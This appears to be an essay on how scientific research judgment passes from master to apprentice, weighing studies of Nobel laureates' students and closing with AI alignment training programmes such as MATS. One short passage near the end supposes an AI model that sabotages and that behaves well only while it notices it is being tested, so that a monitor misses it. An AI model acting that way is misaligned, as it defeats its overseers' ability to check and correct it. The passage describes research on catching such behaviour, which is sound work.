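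The one outsider, Bernard Katz, had to search much harder. The son of a merchant, he had studied medicine at Leipzig and won a prize for his early research. He was of Jewish descent, and in 1935 he wanted to leave Germany and join Hill at University College London. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, had met Katz and knew that Hill was helping German-Jewish scientists, so he acted as go-between. Hill gave Katz a research post and for a time took him into his own home. Katz won the medicine prize in 1970. His early research had shown his talent before he met Hill, but he might not have reached London without Weizmann's and Hill's help.

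### Recruiting for the Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The second group grew out of the Medical Research Council unit that W. L. Bragg set up at Cambridge in 1947, with Max Perutz and John Kendrew as its only researchers at first. The unit became the Laboratory of Molecular Biology. Nineteen men who worked there for at least two years won one of the international awards, and 17 of them won Nobel Prizes.

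None of the 19 were related by blood or marriage. Only four came from scientific families, and the fathers of the group included a baker, a cobbler, a drover and a stonemason. Even so, about the same proportion came from higher professional and managerial families as among the other international winners.

The laboratory relied on scientists elsewhere to recommend recruits. While visiting the United States, Kendrew told the geneticist Salvador Luria that he was looking for new talent, and Luria recommended his former student James Watson. Watson later wrote to Sydney Brenner at the laboratory to recommend Robert Horvitz, a former Harvard graduate student. Luria, Watson, Brenner and Horvitz all won the medicine prize. Other recruits impressed the laboratory's scientists directly. Georges Köhler heard César Milstein speak at a seminar in Basel, showed Milstein some of his own technical work,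 and was offered a postdoctoral position.

These stories support selection, because the scientists were clearly looking for people who were already good. They also show that the search could be unreliable. Francis Crick first tried to join J. D. Bernal's laboratory in London, which turned him down. He had family money to live on until Hill and Richard Keynes helped him join a laboratory in Cambridge, and two years later he moved to Perutz's unit. Kendrew initially rejected Michael Levitt's application for a doctoral place. Levitt, who also came from a fairly wealthy family, drove to Cambridge, found Perutz and asked for a decision. Perutz talked to him and gave him a place for the following year.

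Leading laboratories cannot reliably recognise future laureates, or Crick and Levitt would not have had so much trouble. An equally able applicant with no savings, or less nerve, might have taken a job elsewhere after the first rejection. Bukodi and colleagues regret that biographies record the successes in detail but contain much less about people who never got access to a leading master.

The two cases partly answer Crawford's second objection, because masters and apprentices searched for each other both in the closed world of the physiologists and in the more international world of the molecular biologists. But Bukodi and colleagues chose Cambridge because it had produced so many winners. Laboratories that produced no winners may have found apprentices in much the same way, and only a study of both kinds of laboratory could show whether the search helps explain Cambridge's success.

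### Women in laureates' laboratories

All 19 of the laboratory's prizewinners were men, and the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin was the only woman among the 82 international winners in the Royal Society study. The 2,112 Fellows included 155 women, so a proportionate number of women among the 82 winners would have been six.

Part of the explanation may be who gets to train with leading scientists. Sheltzer and Smith counted the people working in biology laboratories at 24 leading American research institutions (*Elite male faculty in the life sciences employ fewer women*, 2014). Women were 39 per cent of the postdocs and 49 per cent of the graduate students. In the laboratories of the 22 male Nobel laureates in the sample, they averaged 24 per cent of the postdocs and 36 per cent of the graduate students. Men were 90 per cent more likely than women to do their postdoctoral training with a laureate.

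The pattern extended beyond laureates. Women made up an average of 31 per cent of postdocs in laboratories headed by men funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy research charity, and 38 per cent in those headed by other men. Elite men still differed from other men when only full professors were compared, so the difference did not arise simply because older professors employed fewer women. Elite women showed no such pattern, and women outnumbered men in the laboratories of the only two female laureates.

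These posts matter for careers. Sheltzer and Smith traced 144 new assistant professors to 118 of the laboratories they surveyed. Members of the National Academy of Sciences, the leading American scientific academy, ran 58 per cent of these "feeder" laboratories but made up only 13 per cent of the professors surveyed. According to *Research reveals a gender gap in the nation's biology labs* (2014), a news release from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the feeder laboratories employed 14 per cent fewer female postdocs than the others.

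Women may have applied to elite men less often, or elite men may have accepted them less often. Sheltzer and Smith had no data on applications and left the question open. They mention an experiment in which science faculty evaluated applications for a laboratory manager's job that were identical except for the applicant's name. Faculty rated the applicant more competent and offered a higher salary when the name was a man's. This result makes bias plausible, but choosing a postdoc after reading her papers is a different decision.

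Either way, the figures are hard to explain if apprentices and masters match up by ability alone, unless the women in these departments were on average much less able than the men. If they were equally able, some women who could have worked for a laureate trained under someone else instead, and the selection effect would be smaller than if laureates simply got the best people.

### Nominating a protégé

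Zuckerman's examples of laureates lobbying for their protégés don't show how often lobbying changed the result. The fifty-year rule keeps recent nominations secret, and when a protégé wins after a teacher's lobbying, outsiders can't tell whether the candidate was good enough to win without it.

A nomination from a laureate doesn't guarantee success. Perutz nominated Hugh Huxley, the third researcher to join his unit, who helped explain how muscles contract. Huxley won the Royal and Copley medals but never a Nobel.

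In 2021 The Economist concluded from archival research that a nomination from another laureate was the best way to win. *Nobel begets Nobel* mentions this conclusion but notes that the archives for economics are still closed. Even where archives are open, the comparison doesn't by itself show that a laureate's backing helps, because laureates may be better than other nominators at recognising important work, or more cautious about whom they put forward. Their candidates would then win more often even if the committee ignored who had nominated them. A fair test would compare equally good candidates who did and didn't have a laureate behind them.

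### Economists who were good enough to win

Richard Tol tried something close to this in economics, where the nominators are living laureates, every economics professor in the Nordic countries, and a random sample of professors elsewhere. Without access to the nominations, Tol asked whether academic relatives of earlier laureates won more often than other economists whose work was good enough for a prize.

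He started with a published list of heavily cited economists, added others whom he thought worthy, and included everyone who had actually won. For each year he kept those who were alive, over 40 and had not yet won. He then scored how close each candidate was to the earlier laureates. For laureates among a candidate's teachers, the score is

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*d*ⱼ,

where *N* is the number of earlier laureates and *d*ⱼ is the number of steps from the candidate back to laureate *j*. A laureate professor therefore adds one point to the sum, a laureate professor's professor half a point, and so on. Anyone who is not an academic ancestor adds nothing. Tol calculated similar scores for laureates among a candidate's students and fellow students, and divided each score by the highest one that year.

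Candidates whose students or fellow students were laureates were more likely to win, while those whose professors were laureates were less likely to. The second finding seems to contradict Zuckerman's book.

The result for students is the easiest to believe. Wassily Leontief won in 1973, three years after his student Paul Samuelson, and Robert Wilson won in 2020 after his students Alvin Roth and Bengt Holmström. Tol suggests that a student's prize may renew interest in the professor's earlier work on which the student built. The new laureate can also nominate the professor, so apprentices may sometimes sponsor their masters.

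The estimated effect of fellow students is too large to take literally. In Tol's simplest model, moving from the lowest to the highest score multiplies the odds of winning by more than 50,000. He attributes the result to a few concentrated academic families, such as the students of Leontief, Samuelson, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Only fellow students who had won in the previous ten years made a clear difference. They may have nominated their old classmates, or the committee may have been working through a field in which several of them were active.

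The negative effect Tol found for laureate professors depends partly on how his model accounts for a candidate's fellow students. Peter Diamond, for instance, won in 2010, after his professor, Solow, had won in 1987 and another of Solow's students, George Akerlof, had won in 2001. Like many candidates, Diamond had both a laureate professor and a laureate fellow student, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Tol left fellow students out, the effect of laureate professors became positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

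Tol also looked for signs of patronage by separating living professors from dead ones, who can't write nomination letters. If laureates helped their former students at this stage, having a living laureate professor should have been an advantage, but the estimate was negative. He then separated professors who had won in the past ten years from those who had won earlier, but the working paper prints identical numbers for both comparisons. One set may be a copying error, so it is safer not to count them as separate results.

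### Why a negative result can hide a benefit

Tol lists 27 laureates who won after one of their professors did, and only seven who won after one of their students did. Having a laureate professor is common among both the winners and the other candidates, and Tol's model compares only these two groups. Training may have had most of its effect before anyone became a candidate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 economists train under laureates and 10,000 equally able ones train under non-laureates. In the first group, 50 become candidates and 10 win. In the second, 100 become candidates and 30 win.

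| | Trained under laureates | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Candidates | 50 | 100 |
| Winners | 10 | 30 |
| Winners as a share of candidates | 20% | 30% |
| Winners as a share of all economists | 1% | 0.3% |

A beginner who trained under a laureate was more than three times as likely to win as one who didn't, because she was five times as likely to become a candidate. Among candidates, however, laureates' students were less likely to win than the others. This may be because, without a famous professor, only the most original scientists attracted enough attention to be considered.

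The same reversal appears for universities in Tol's data. Among candidates, those with doctorates from Harvard, Chicago, MIT, Princeton and several other leading universities were less likely to win than those from smaller, less prestigious programmes. This is probably because a Harvard doctorate helps a good economist become a candidate, while someone from a lesser-known department has to be exceptional to get that far.

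Tol supposes that studying under a laureate improves an economist's chance of being considered for the prize, but his results can't show whether training, selection or sponsorship would be the reason. He suggests that future research start at an earlier stage, perhaps with every economist who has published in one of the five leading journals. That would show which of them become candidates, but some would already owe their first important paper to a laureate's teaching or introduction.

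## Studies that try to separate training from selection

An experiment could separate training from selection by randomly assigning a few hundred equally promising students to either great scientists or competent ones. Selection could not explain any later gap between the two groups. Nobody has run such an experiment, since it might harm the students assigned to the competent scientists. Researchers have instead compared people who were already similar, or looked for events that forcibly separated students from their masters.

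### Matching masters instead of students

Matching is the usual substitute for assigning students to mentors at random. A researcher compares someone who trained under a prizewinner with people who didn't but whose records are otherwise similar, such as chemists from an equally good university who started in the same year. This removes the effect of everything the researcher matched on, but not of unrecorded differences, unless they correlate with the recorded ones.

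In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) asked whether a master's ability to do celebrated research helps apprentices succeed. They could not measure how able the apprentices had been on arrival, so they matched the masters. If able students and leading scientists seek each other out, two masters with the same record and reputation should attract equally able students. If one of these masters also has a talent that isn't visible yet, his students are exposed to it but could not have chosen him for it, so a later gap between the two groups of students would be due to that talent.

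They took a later scientific prize as the sign of hidden talent. Their data cover 37,157 masters and apprentices in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. They grouped masters who would later win a prize with masters who never won one but resembled them in eleven ways: discipline, gender, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index, journal standing, university rank, research topics, number of co-authors and number of students.

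Features that change over a career had to match year by year, from the masters' first papers until the future winner's first prize. This is stricter than matching on totals, which could pair a scientist whose best work was long past with one just reaching his peak, a clear difference to a student choosing between them. After matching, the future winners and the others did not differ significantly in citations, output, h-index, co-authors or students.

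### Why the prize had to come later

The comparison would be almost useless if the masters had already won, because a prize attracts applicants and money and makes people look more kindly on anyone from the winner's laboratory. Ma and colleagues therefore counted only apprentices who graduated before the year their master won. A second, stricter sample included only those who graduated at least ten years before the prize, because hardly anyone can predict a prize that far ahead.

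But a master's later prize can still help an apprentice win awards. Someone who graduates in 1980 under a master who wins in 1992 may be considered for her first major award in 1995, with a prizewinner writing her letters of support. Ma and colleagues argue that after ten years she has made her own reputation. That is a good reason to think she doesn't depend on her master's fame, but he can still nominate her. A cleaner comparison would count only the honours that apprentices won before their masters won the prize.

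When a master wins the prize after training his students, they can also have helped him win it. A study of established winners would have this problem to a lesser degree. Suppose two masters are identical, but one happens to take on an exceptional student. Her experiments turn his modest project into a discovery, he wins a prize 15 years later, and eventually she wins one too. A researcher would conclude that he had hidden talent and that she benefited from it. Matching on citations reduces this problem, because a great discovery usually raises a master's citations before it wins him a prize, so he is compared with masters who are equally well cited. Matching can't remove the problem entirely, because prize committees respond to things that citation counts don't measure.

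### From fivefold to twofold

The apprentices of future winners did much better than those of the matched masters. This table gives their relative chances, first in the raw data and then in a regression.

| Apprentice's success | Graduated before the master's prize | Graduated at least 10 years before it | Regression estimate, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.9) |
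| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |
| High citation impact | 1.8 | 2.0 | – |

The regression also covered "superstars", defined as scientists who had won a prize, belonged to the Academy and were in the top quarter of their field by citations. The apprentices of future winners were 5.4 times as likely to become superstars in the raw data and 1.5 times as likely in the regression. The intervals in the table, calculated from the standard errors that Ma and colleagues report, show that the result for prizes is fairly secure, while the one for Academy election only just excludes no effect. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues describe these results as a two- to fourfold increase, which is higher than most of the regression estimates and lower than most of the raw ones.

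The estimates shrink because the regression adjusts for factors including the apprentice's citations, number of co-authors, university, place in the order of the master's students, and whether the master belonged to the National Academy. Some of these adjustments probably go too far. If a master teaches an apprentice to do better research, she will be cited more, so comparing her only with equally cited people removes part of the benefit of her training. The twofold difference therefore compares the prizes won by apprentices of future winners with those won by other people with similar citation records, and is not simply a more accurate version of the fivefold difference.

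Sponsorship would produce that pattern, and the estimates for Academy members also suggest sponsorship. Having a master in the Academy was associated with about 2.1 times the odds of election to it, a larger difference than having a future prizewinner as master. Existing members choose the new ones, so a master who is a member can help directly. But good judgment about important problems could also produce the pattern, if prize committees recognise a fundamental result that is not cited unusually often.

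A moderate improvement across a whole laboratory can explain, without any favouritism, why the raw gap is so much larger for prizes than for citations. If the quality of scientists' work follows a bell curve, and a master shifts his apprentices up by half a standard deviation, they are 1.7 times as likely as others to be in the top quarter but nearly five times as likely to be in the top thousandth.

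An earlier regression, in Ma and Uzzi's *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science* (2018), comes closer to removing the effect of who wins a first prize, because it compares only scientists who had already won one. It used the 639 winners with full data and controlled for h-index and number of papers before the prize, discipline, university and graduation year. Those with a prizewinning master won about 12 per cent more prizes, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 21 per cent.

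That advantage is small compared with those in the later study, but everyone in the comparison, like Tol's candidates in economics, had already passed the hardest stage of selection. Winners with a prizewinning co-author had about 17 per cent fewer prizes, contrary to what Ma and Uzzi had expected. They suggest that the famous co-author gets most of the credit, another instance of the Matthew effect. If so, a famous master could reduce an apprentice's recognition for as long as they publish together.

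### Talent that the match could have missed

Two masters with the same record may not attract the same students. One may be known among colleagues for asking unusually good questions long before he wins a prize, and a well-informed undergraduate could hear about him from her tutor. A master who is good at choosing problems may also be good at choosing apprentices, in which case the design counts their ability as an effect of his teaching.

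Ma and colleagues looked for signs that the future winners' apprentices had been more able from the start, and found none. These apprentices and the comparison group got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, with 5.1 and 5.3 per cent in the top category, and later supervised similar numbers of students. A sample with data from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, also showed no significant difference. The IQ comparison is weak evidence because intelligence tests measure little of what the laureates meant by taste. The job placements are more useful because hiring committees had read the applicants' work and letters. But a master's influence should be visible by the end of a doctorate, so the similar placements imply either that the training had had little effect by then or that the committees couldn't see it.

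In their first decade, the future winners' apprentices averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other group, and published less. About ten years after graduation, the order reversed. Ma and colleagues think the early deficit makes their result more convincing, because early leads in science usually grow.

The late reversal fits the laureates' stories rather well, because apprentices who choose hard problems and leave minor results unpublished should look worse at first and better later. But Li and colleagues report that future laureates are already far ahead of their contemporaries in their first five years. A slow start is therefore not typical of future laureates, though it may be common among the much larger group of people whom future prizewinners train. Sponsorship could also explain the timing, since some of the masters had won their prizes by the time their apprentices were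 ten years past graduation.

Unmeasured talent alone could explain the twofold difference if enough of the future winners' students had it. If a gift makes students five times as likely to win a prize, and 10 per cent of the matched masters' students have it, about 49 per cent of the future winners' students would need to have it to produce a ratio of 2.1. That is hard to believe if hiring committees noticed no difference between the groups. If the gift makes students 20 times as likely to win, however, the share needed falls to 27 per cent. A rare gift for choosing problems, which shows only when the problems turn out to matter, could be distributed like that.

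Selection on traits visible at the time therefore probably does not explain the whole gap. Research taste that apprentices already had when they arrived could still explain it, but that taste is hard to distinguish from what masters are supposed to teach.

### Doing best on topics of their own

Apprentices succeeded more often when they worked on topics different from their master's and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the master. This surprised Ma and colleagues, since one would expect the next star to come from a famous laboratory's most successful line of research. They cite a study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly chose people with careers much like their own as their most successful protégés. Masters may be poor judges of their protégés' success because they notice success most easily when it looks like their own.

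The size of the difference is uncertain because the article's text and regression table give different figures. According to the text, going from writing no papers with the master to writing all of them with the master lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5. In the table, the drop is about 2.8. For a more realistic change, from 10 to 30 per cent of an apprentice's papers, the odds of a prize would fall by 26 per cent using the text's figure and by 43 per cent using the table's.

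Part of this is probably the effect of a long career. Most scientists write their first papers with an adviser. Someone who leaves research after four papers may have written all of them that way, while someone who stays for 40 years writes hundreds more and moves through several topics. Success can therefore cause independence as well as result from it. The regression controls for the apprentice's citations and number of co-authors, but that doesn't fully remove the effect of having stayed in science. The data therefore don't show whether a student would benefit from dropping her adviser's topic in her second year.

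The apprentices who stayed closest to their masters did not do best, which suggests that apprentices did not succeed mainly by inheriting a fashionable topic, a rare instrument or a place in an established programme. The successful ones took away something they could use on new problems. Randy Schekman, whose career looks typical of the successful apprentices in these data, took Arthur Kornberg's biochemistry into a field that Kornberg did not work in.

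Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors passed on tacit knowledge, including skill in choosing problems, framing questions and presenting results. Uzzi went further in Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, telling apprentices to use their mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground. But the study didn't measure tacit knowledge or check for the kind of transmission that Miton and DeDeo modelled. Native talent carries over to a new topic as easily as good teaching does, and talented people are also more likely to leave their master's topic. Confidence and a good letter of recommendation can help in a new topic too.

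A direct test would measure students' judgment before and after training. Researchers could ask students to rank a set of proposed projects in their field when they begin and again when they finish, then wait to see which projects succeeded. If students of future prizewinners started level with the others and improved more, training would be the natural explanation. If they were already ahead at the start, selection would explain much of their advantage.

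### Attention from the master

The number of students a master takes may also matter. In the regression by Ma and colleagues, apprentices did worse if their master had many students, and also if they were among the master's later students. Ma and colleagues interpret both results as signs of how much attention each apprentice received.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, had already asked whether students of prolific advisers become prolific advisers. They used records of 114,666 mathematicians, going back to 1637, from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database. They measured "fecundity", the number of students a mathematician trains. Students of advisers who trained few people later trained 37 per cent more students than expected.

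That looks like a benefit of individual attention. It could also come from gaps in the records, like those in the Academic Family Tree, if obscure advisers are recorded mainly when one of their few students became well known. Training many students also isn't the same as doing important mathematics, though the two tend to go together.

The adviser's age is a better clue for separating training from selection. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues report that in Malmgren's data the students of older advisers went on to train fewer people. If selection by reputation were the cause, those students should have trained more, since advisers usually become better known with age and can choose from more applicants. The pattern is easier to explain if older advisers have less time for students or work on subjects that are going out of fashion.

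### Two masters with different expertise

Many scientists have at least two masters, one for the doctorate and another for postdoctoral work. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) asked in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* which master matters more and whether it helps if the two work on different things. They compared 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, with recorded doctoral and postdoctoral advisers.

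Liénard and colleagues counted a trainee as having continued in research if he or she later trained at least one person. About 60 per cent of trainees never did. The researchers measured how similar two scientists' work was by comparing the words in their abstracts, giving more weight to distinctive words and leaving out papers the two had written together. They used only papers from before the end of the postdoctoral period, so that similarity could not result from a long later career.

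Trainees were more likely to continue in academia if their two advisers did dissimilar work but their own work was close to both. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis. A physicist who studies optics for her doctorate and then joins a laboratory that works on nerve cells might build a new kind of microscope that neither adviser could have built alone. If she dropped optics, she would lose the advantage of two different teachers.

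This result qualifies the advice to be independent. Success was associated with closeness to one's advisers during training, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it was associated with distance from the master over a whole career. Both findings can hold if apprentices first absorb their masters' approaches and then apply them elsewhere. The studies also measured different kinds of success, and getting a permanent position requires much less than winning a prize.

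The postdoctoral adviser mattered more in most respects. For each additional person that adviser trained per decade, the trainee's odds of continuing rose by 8.9 per cent, so ten more would correspond to about 2.3 times the odds. If this is a training effect, it supports Zuckerman's decision to count postdoctoral years as apprenticeship.

But selection should also be stronger at the postdoctoral stage. A laboratory choosing new graduate students must judge them mostly by their marks and references, whereas one choosing a postdoc can read the candidate's thesis and papers. Liénard and colleagues tested two versions of the selection explanation. Moving from a less prolific doctoral adviser to a more prolific postdoctoral one made no difference beyond the two advisers' separate effects. Moving closer to the work of a prolific adviser, as someone entering a thriving field might do, also made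 no further difference. Both tests concern strategies for choosing an adviser, so neither rules out the simplest possibility, that busy, successful laboratories hire better people.

Training under very different teachers can also go wrong. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) analysed 95,502 scientists, mostly mathematicians, who earned doctorates between the end of the Second World War and 2000. Each additional supervisor was associated with 28 per cent lower odds of never training a student, and with 29 per cent more students among scientists in a position to train them. Among 9,296 people with exactly two supervisors, those whose supervisors came from unrelated academic lineages had about 14 per cent higher odds of training nobody than those with closely related supervisors, but the ones who did get positions trained about 7 per cent more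 students.

Wuestman and colleagues call this a high-risk, high-gain strategy. Their measure of intellectual difference is rough, because it depends only on how far back two people's nearest common academic ancestor is. Liénard and colleagues had found that a similar measure predicted little, while the comparison of abstracts predicted a good deal. The benefit of a second supervisor may also be partly a selection effect, because skilled students may seek out more supervisors. Wuestman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the bias is small.

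Colleagues in the same group can also help. *Birth of prominent scientists* (2018) reports a regression in which scientists who entered research with a highly productive colleague were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves. Early collaboration with someone from a highly productive group had almost the same effect, even apart from any effect of the individual star. This fits Hans Krebs's belief that he had learned as much from the people around Otto Warburg as from Warburg. However, this evidence is no better protected against selection, because good groups choose their newcomers too.

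### Postdocs who learned to patent

A master's influence on an apprentice's attitudes is easier to study when the apprentice didn't choose the master for those attitudes. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, asked whether young biomedical scientists become more likely to patent if their postdoctoral adviser does. Patents are public, and scientists disagree about whether academics should seek them, so taking one out reveals something about a scientist's attitude to commercial work.

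Postdocs choose a laboratory mainly for its science, and may know or care little about whether its head holds patents. If so, those who join patenting advisers start with attitudes to commerce similar to those of other postdocs, at least once researchers adjust for subject and the other factors on which postdocs and advisers chose each other. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart made this adjustment statistically and also interviewed scientists about how they had chosen. They concluded that young scientists do adopt their advisers' orientation towards commercial science.

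This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing an attitude pass from master to apprentice. The main alternative explanation is subject matter. A laboratory that makes antibodies has more to patent than one that studies how fruit flies age, so a postdoc may patent because her experiments produced something worth protecting. She may also have learned something practical from her adviser, such as whom to call at the university's licensing office, without changing her opinion of commerce.

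The same design would not work as well for research taste, because ambitious students choose masters for their taste. It might work for some standards, such as how many times a laboratory repeats an experiment before publishing it, which hardly any applicant knows. If apprentices from laboratories that repeated everything three times still did so in their own laboratories ten years later, selection would be an unlikely explanation.

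### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best professors almost at once, while others lost nobody. The government did not choose whom to dismiss by how promising their students were, so the dismissals are closer to random assignment than anything a researcher could arrange.

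The economist Fabian Waldinger studied German university departments that lost professors to Nazi dismissals. In 2010 he reported that the careers of doctoral students in those departments suffered badly. In 2012 he reported no corresponding loss in the research of the scientists who kept their posts there.

If both results are right, losing brilliant teachers harms beginners more than losing brilliant colleagues harms established scientists. The training explanation predicts this, since people still learning to do research have more to lose. An explanation based on selection alone does not, because the dismissals did not change who the students were.

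However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching. A student whose professor had to leave also lost a patron who could recommend her for a job, and sometimes perhaps the only examiner who understood her thesis. Ham, Quistorff and Weinberg (2025), in *Recombinant Innovation, Novel Ideas, and the Start of Nobel Prize-Winning Work*, add that the harm to students could partly reflect more competition among them. The result for colleagues may also combine two opposite effects. If a physicist writes one fewer paper a year because he has lost good conversation, but one more because he has fewer rivals, his output stays the same even though his colleagues had been helping him.

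George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1992, and tried to separate the effect of the ideas they brought from the effect of their competition with Americans for jobs and journal space. Waldinger's setting is also unusual because German universities in the 1930s changed in many ways besides losing professors. His studies are good evidence that strong teachers mattered to students there, but they don't measure how much better it is to work under a future laureate than under another competent scientist. That difference is much smaller than the difference between having a professor and losing one.

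### When laureates begin their prize-winning work

Ham, Quistorff and Weinberg examined what was happening in laureates' early careers when they began the work that later won them the prize. They studied laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1901 to 2003 and recorded where each was in every year. They used autobiographies, Nobel committee statements and other sources to date the start of the prize-winning work, which they defined as when a scientist took up the broad line of research behind it.

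Starting took 10.57 years on average, counted from three years before the doctorate or other highest degree. Being in a new location, meaning a city where the scientist had not been for at least five years, was associated with an earlier start, as was being in more than one place during the year. The researchers estimate that someone who moved every two years would start about 2.0 years earlier than someone who never moved, and that someone who was always in several places would start 2.5 years earlier than someone who never was. They attribute this to contact with ideas that had not been brought together before, an explanation similar to intellectual synthesis.

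These predictions are for extreme cases, since laureates spent 87 to 88 per cent of their time in one familiar location and nobody is likely to spend a whole career in several cities at once. In the year the work began, however, 21 per cent were in a new location and also in more than one location, compared with 13 per cent of the time before that and 4 per cent afterwards.

The direction of cause is uncertain because scientists decide when to move. A chemist who has just had a good idea may move to the one laboratory with the right equipment, in which case the idea caused the move. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that readers may prefer not to interpret the estimates as causal. They do control for the number of current and future laureates in the same field and city, which makes it less likely that moving helps only by bringing people closer to famous colleagues. But everyone in the study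 eventually won a Nobel Prize, so it can't show whether moving makes winning more likely.

The result matters for apprenticeships because joining a master usually means moving, which also exposes the apprentice to new methods and colleagues. A study that attributes every change after the move to the master will overstate his personal influence, unless it compares his apprentices with people who moved just as far to work with someone else.

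The table compares the designs by how they deal with masters and apprentices choosing each other.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Protection against selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Apprentices of future prizewinners and of matched masters | 2.1 times as likely to win a prize after adjustment | Fairly good, except for talent that nobody could see |
| Ma and Uzzi | Prizewinners with and without a prizewinning master | About 12% more prizes | Weak, since all had already won once |
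| Malmgren and colleagues | Students of advisers who trained few or many people | 37% more students than expected if the adviser trained few | Weak |
| Liénard and colleagues | Trainees whose two advisers did similar or dissimilar work | Dissimilar advisers went with better odds of continuing | Partial, with tests of two strategies for choosing advisers |
| Wuestman and colleagues | Scientists with one or more supervisors | 29% more students per additional supervisor, among those in a position to train them | Weak |
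| Azoulay, Liu and Stuart | Postdocs of advisers who did or didn't patent | Postdocs took on their advisers' attitude to patenting | Good, if postdocs chose advisers for other reasons |
| Waldinger | Departments that did or didn't lose professors | Harm to students but not to colleagues | Strong, though sponsorship and competition changed too |
| Ham and colleagues | Laureates' years in new or familiar places | Work began 2.0 years earlier with a move every two years | Weak, since scientists chose when to move |

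## How research judgment is taught in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many learned the work much as Hans Krebs learned biochemistry, by working with an established researcher for a while. But the biochemists Krebs joined had a long record of results that other laboratories could check. Alignment is a young field, and its researchers still disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them.

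Alignment researchers who worry that an AI model might deceive its users can approach the problem in different ways. One researcher looks inside the model for signs of deception, as part of a field called interpretability. Another assumes that the model can't be trusted and builds a system to catch it misbehaving, an approach called AI control. A more mathematical researcher may try to work out when people could ever be justified in trusting such a model. MATS, a fellowship that trains alignment researchers, has research groups covering all of these approaches on its programme page, *Summer 2026*.

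A good result doesn't necessarily settle the disagreement. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 sabotage attempts in a test, its builder has a result that others can repeat. But a critic can reply that a more capable model would notice the test and behave until it was over. They may agree on the result and still disagree about whether the work brings anyone closer to a safe system, because the systems that worry the critic don't exist yet. Alignment researchers therefore usually take longer to discover a mistake than a chemist who has made the wrong compound.

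### MATS and other training routes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) planned its largest programme to date for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, on a project they develop with one or more mentors. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80 per cent of applicants in recent cohorts received. MATS scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December 2026, as it moved to three cohorts a year.

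Training places are scarce. In a review of its selection process, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes in 2026.

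Some MATS fellows train at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit looking for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. They work in its offices and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. In another MATS group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some before saying which they want. MATS compares applying to its mentors with applying to PhD supervisors, but doctoral students get much longer contact, usually several years with one adviser.

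Most MATS alumni stay in the field. On its page for the next round of applications, MATS reports that 75 per cent of pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. An earlier announcement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, gave a figure of about 80 per cent and said that around 10 per cent of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. The 75 and 80 per cent figures may cover different people and kinds of job, so they are not good evidence of a decline.

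Neither percentage measures the effect of the training. People who apply to MATS already want to do this kind of work, and MATS turns most of them away, so its alumni could be impressive even if the programme taught them nothing.

Alumni also credit MATS with more than teaching. In its survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, the most common answer. Another benefit, a stronger résumé, was named by 30, while 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. These last three benefits could be closer to sponsorship than to training. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

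References also matter for admission. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* notes that, of all reference types, those from AI safety organisations best predict whether mentors will rank an applicant among those they want. These references only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings of the fellows, and most of that predictive power disappeared once other information about the applicant was included. A referee from inside the field therefore seems to help applicants get in more than it helps identify who will do well. The data come from a single cohort, so they are only weak evidence of sponsorship.

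### A few months and a few years

MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. That adds up to at least 10 to 12 hours over the main programme, and a year's extension at the same rate would add about 50. Otto Warburg met Emil Fischer almost daily for three years, which would come to about 375 hours even at half an hour per working day.

The gap in useful teaching may be smaller than the gap in hours. Besides their mentors, fellows have one another and MATS's research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help with strategy and get them unstuck. In a 2024 MATS survey, 82 per cent of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, while 72 per cent said this of mentorship. The less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring.

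The Glasgow physicists learned how to measure sapphire in three weeks of contact, but they were experienced physicists and could tell from a number on a screen when they had succeeded. A MATS mentor can similarly correct a badly designed experiment in twelve weeks. But it may take years to find out whether the project was worth doing, and a fellow may leave before seeing the mentor abandon a whole line of research.

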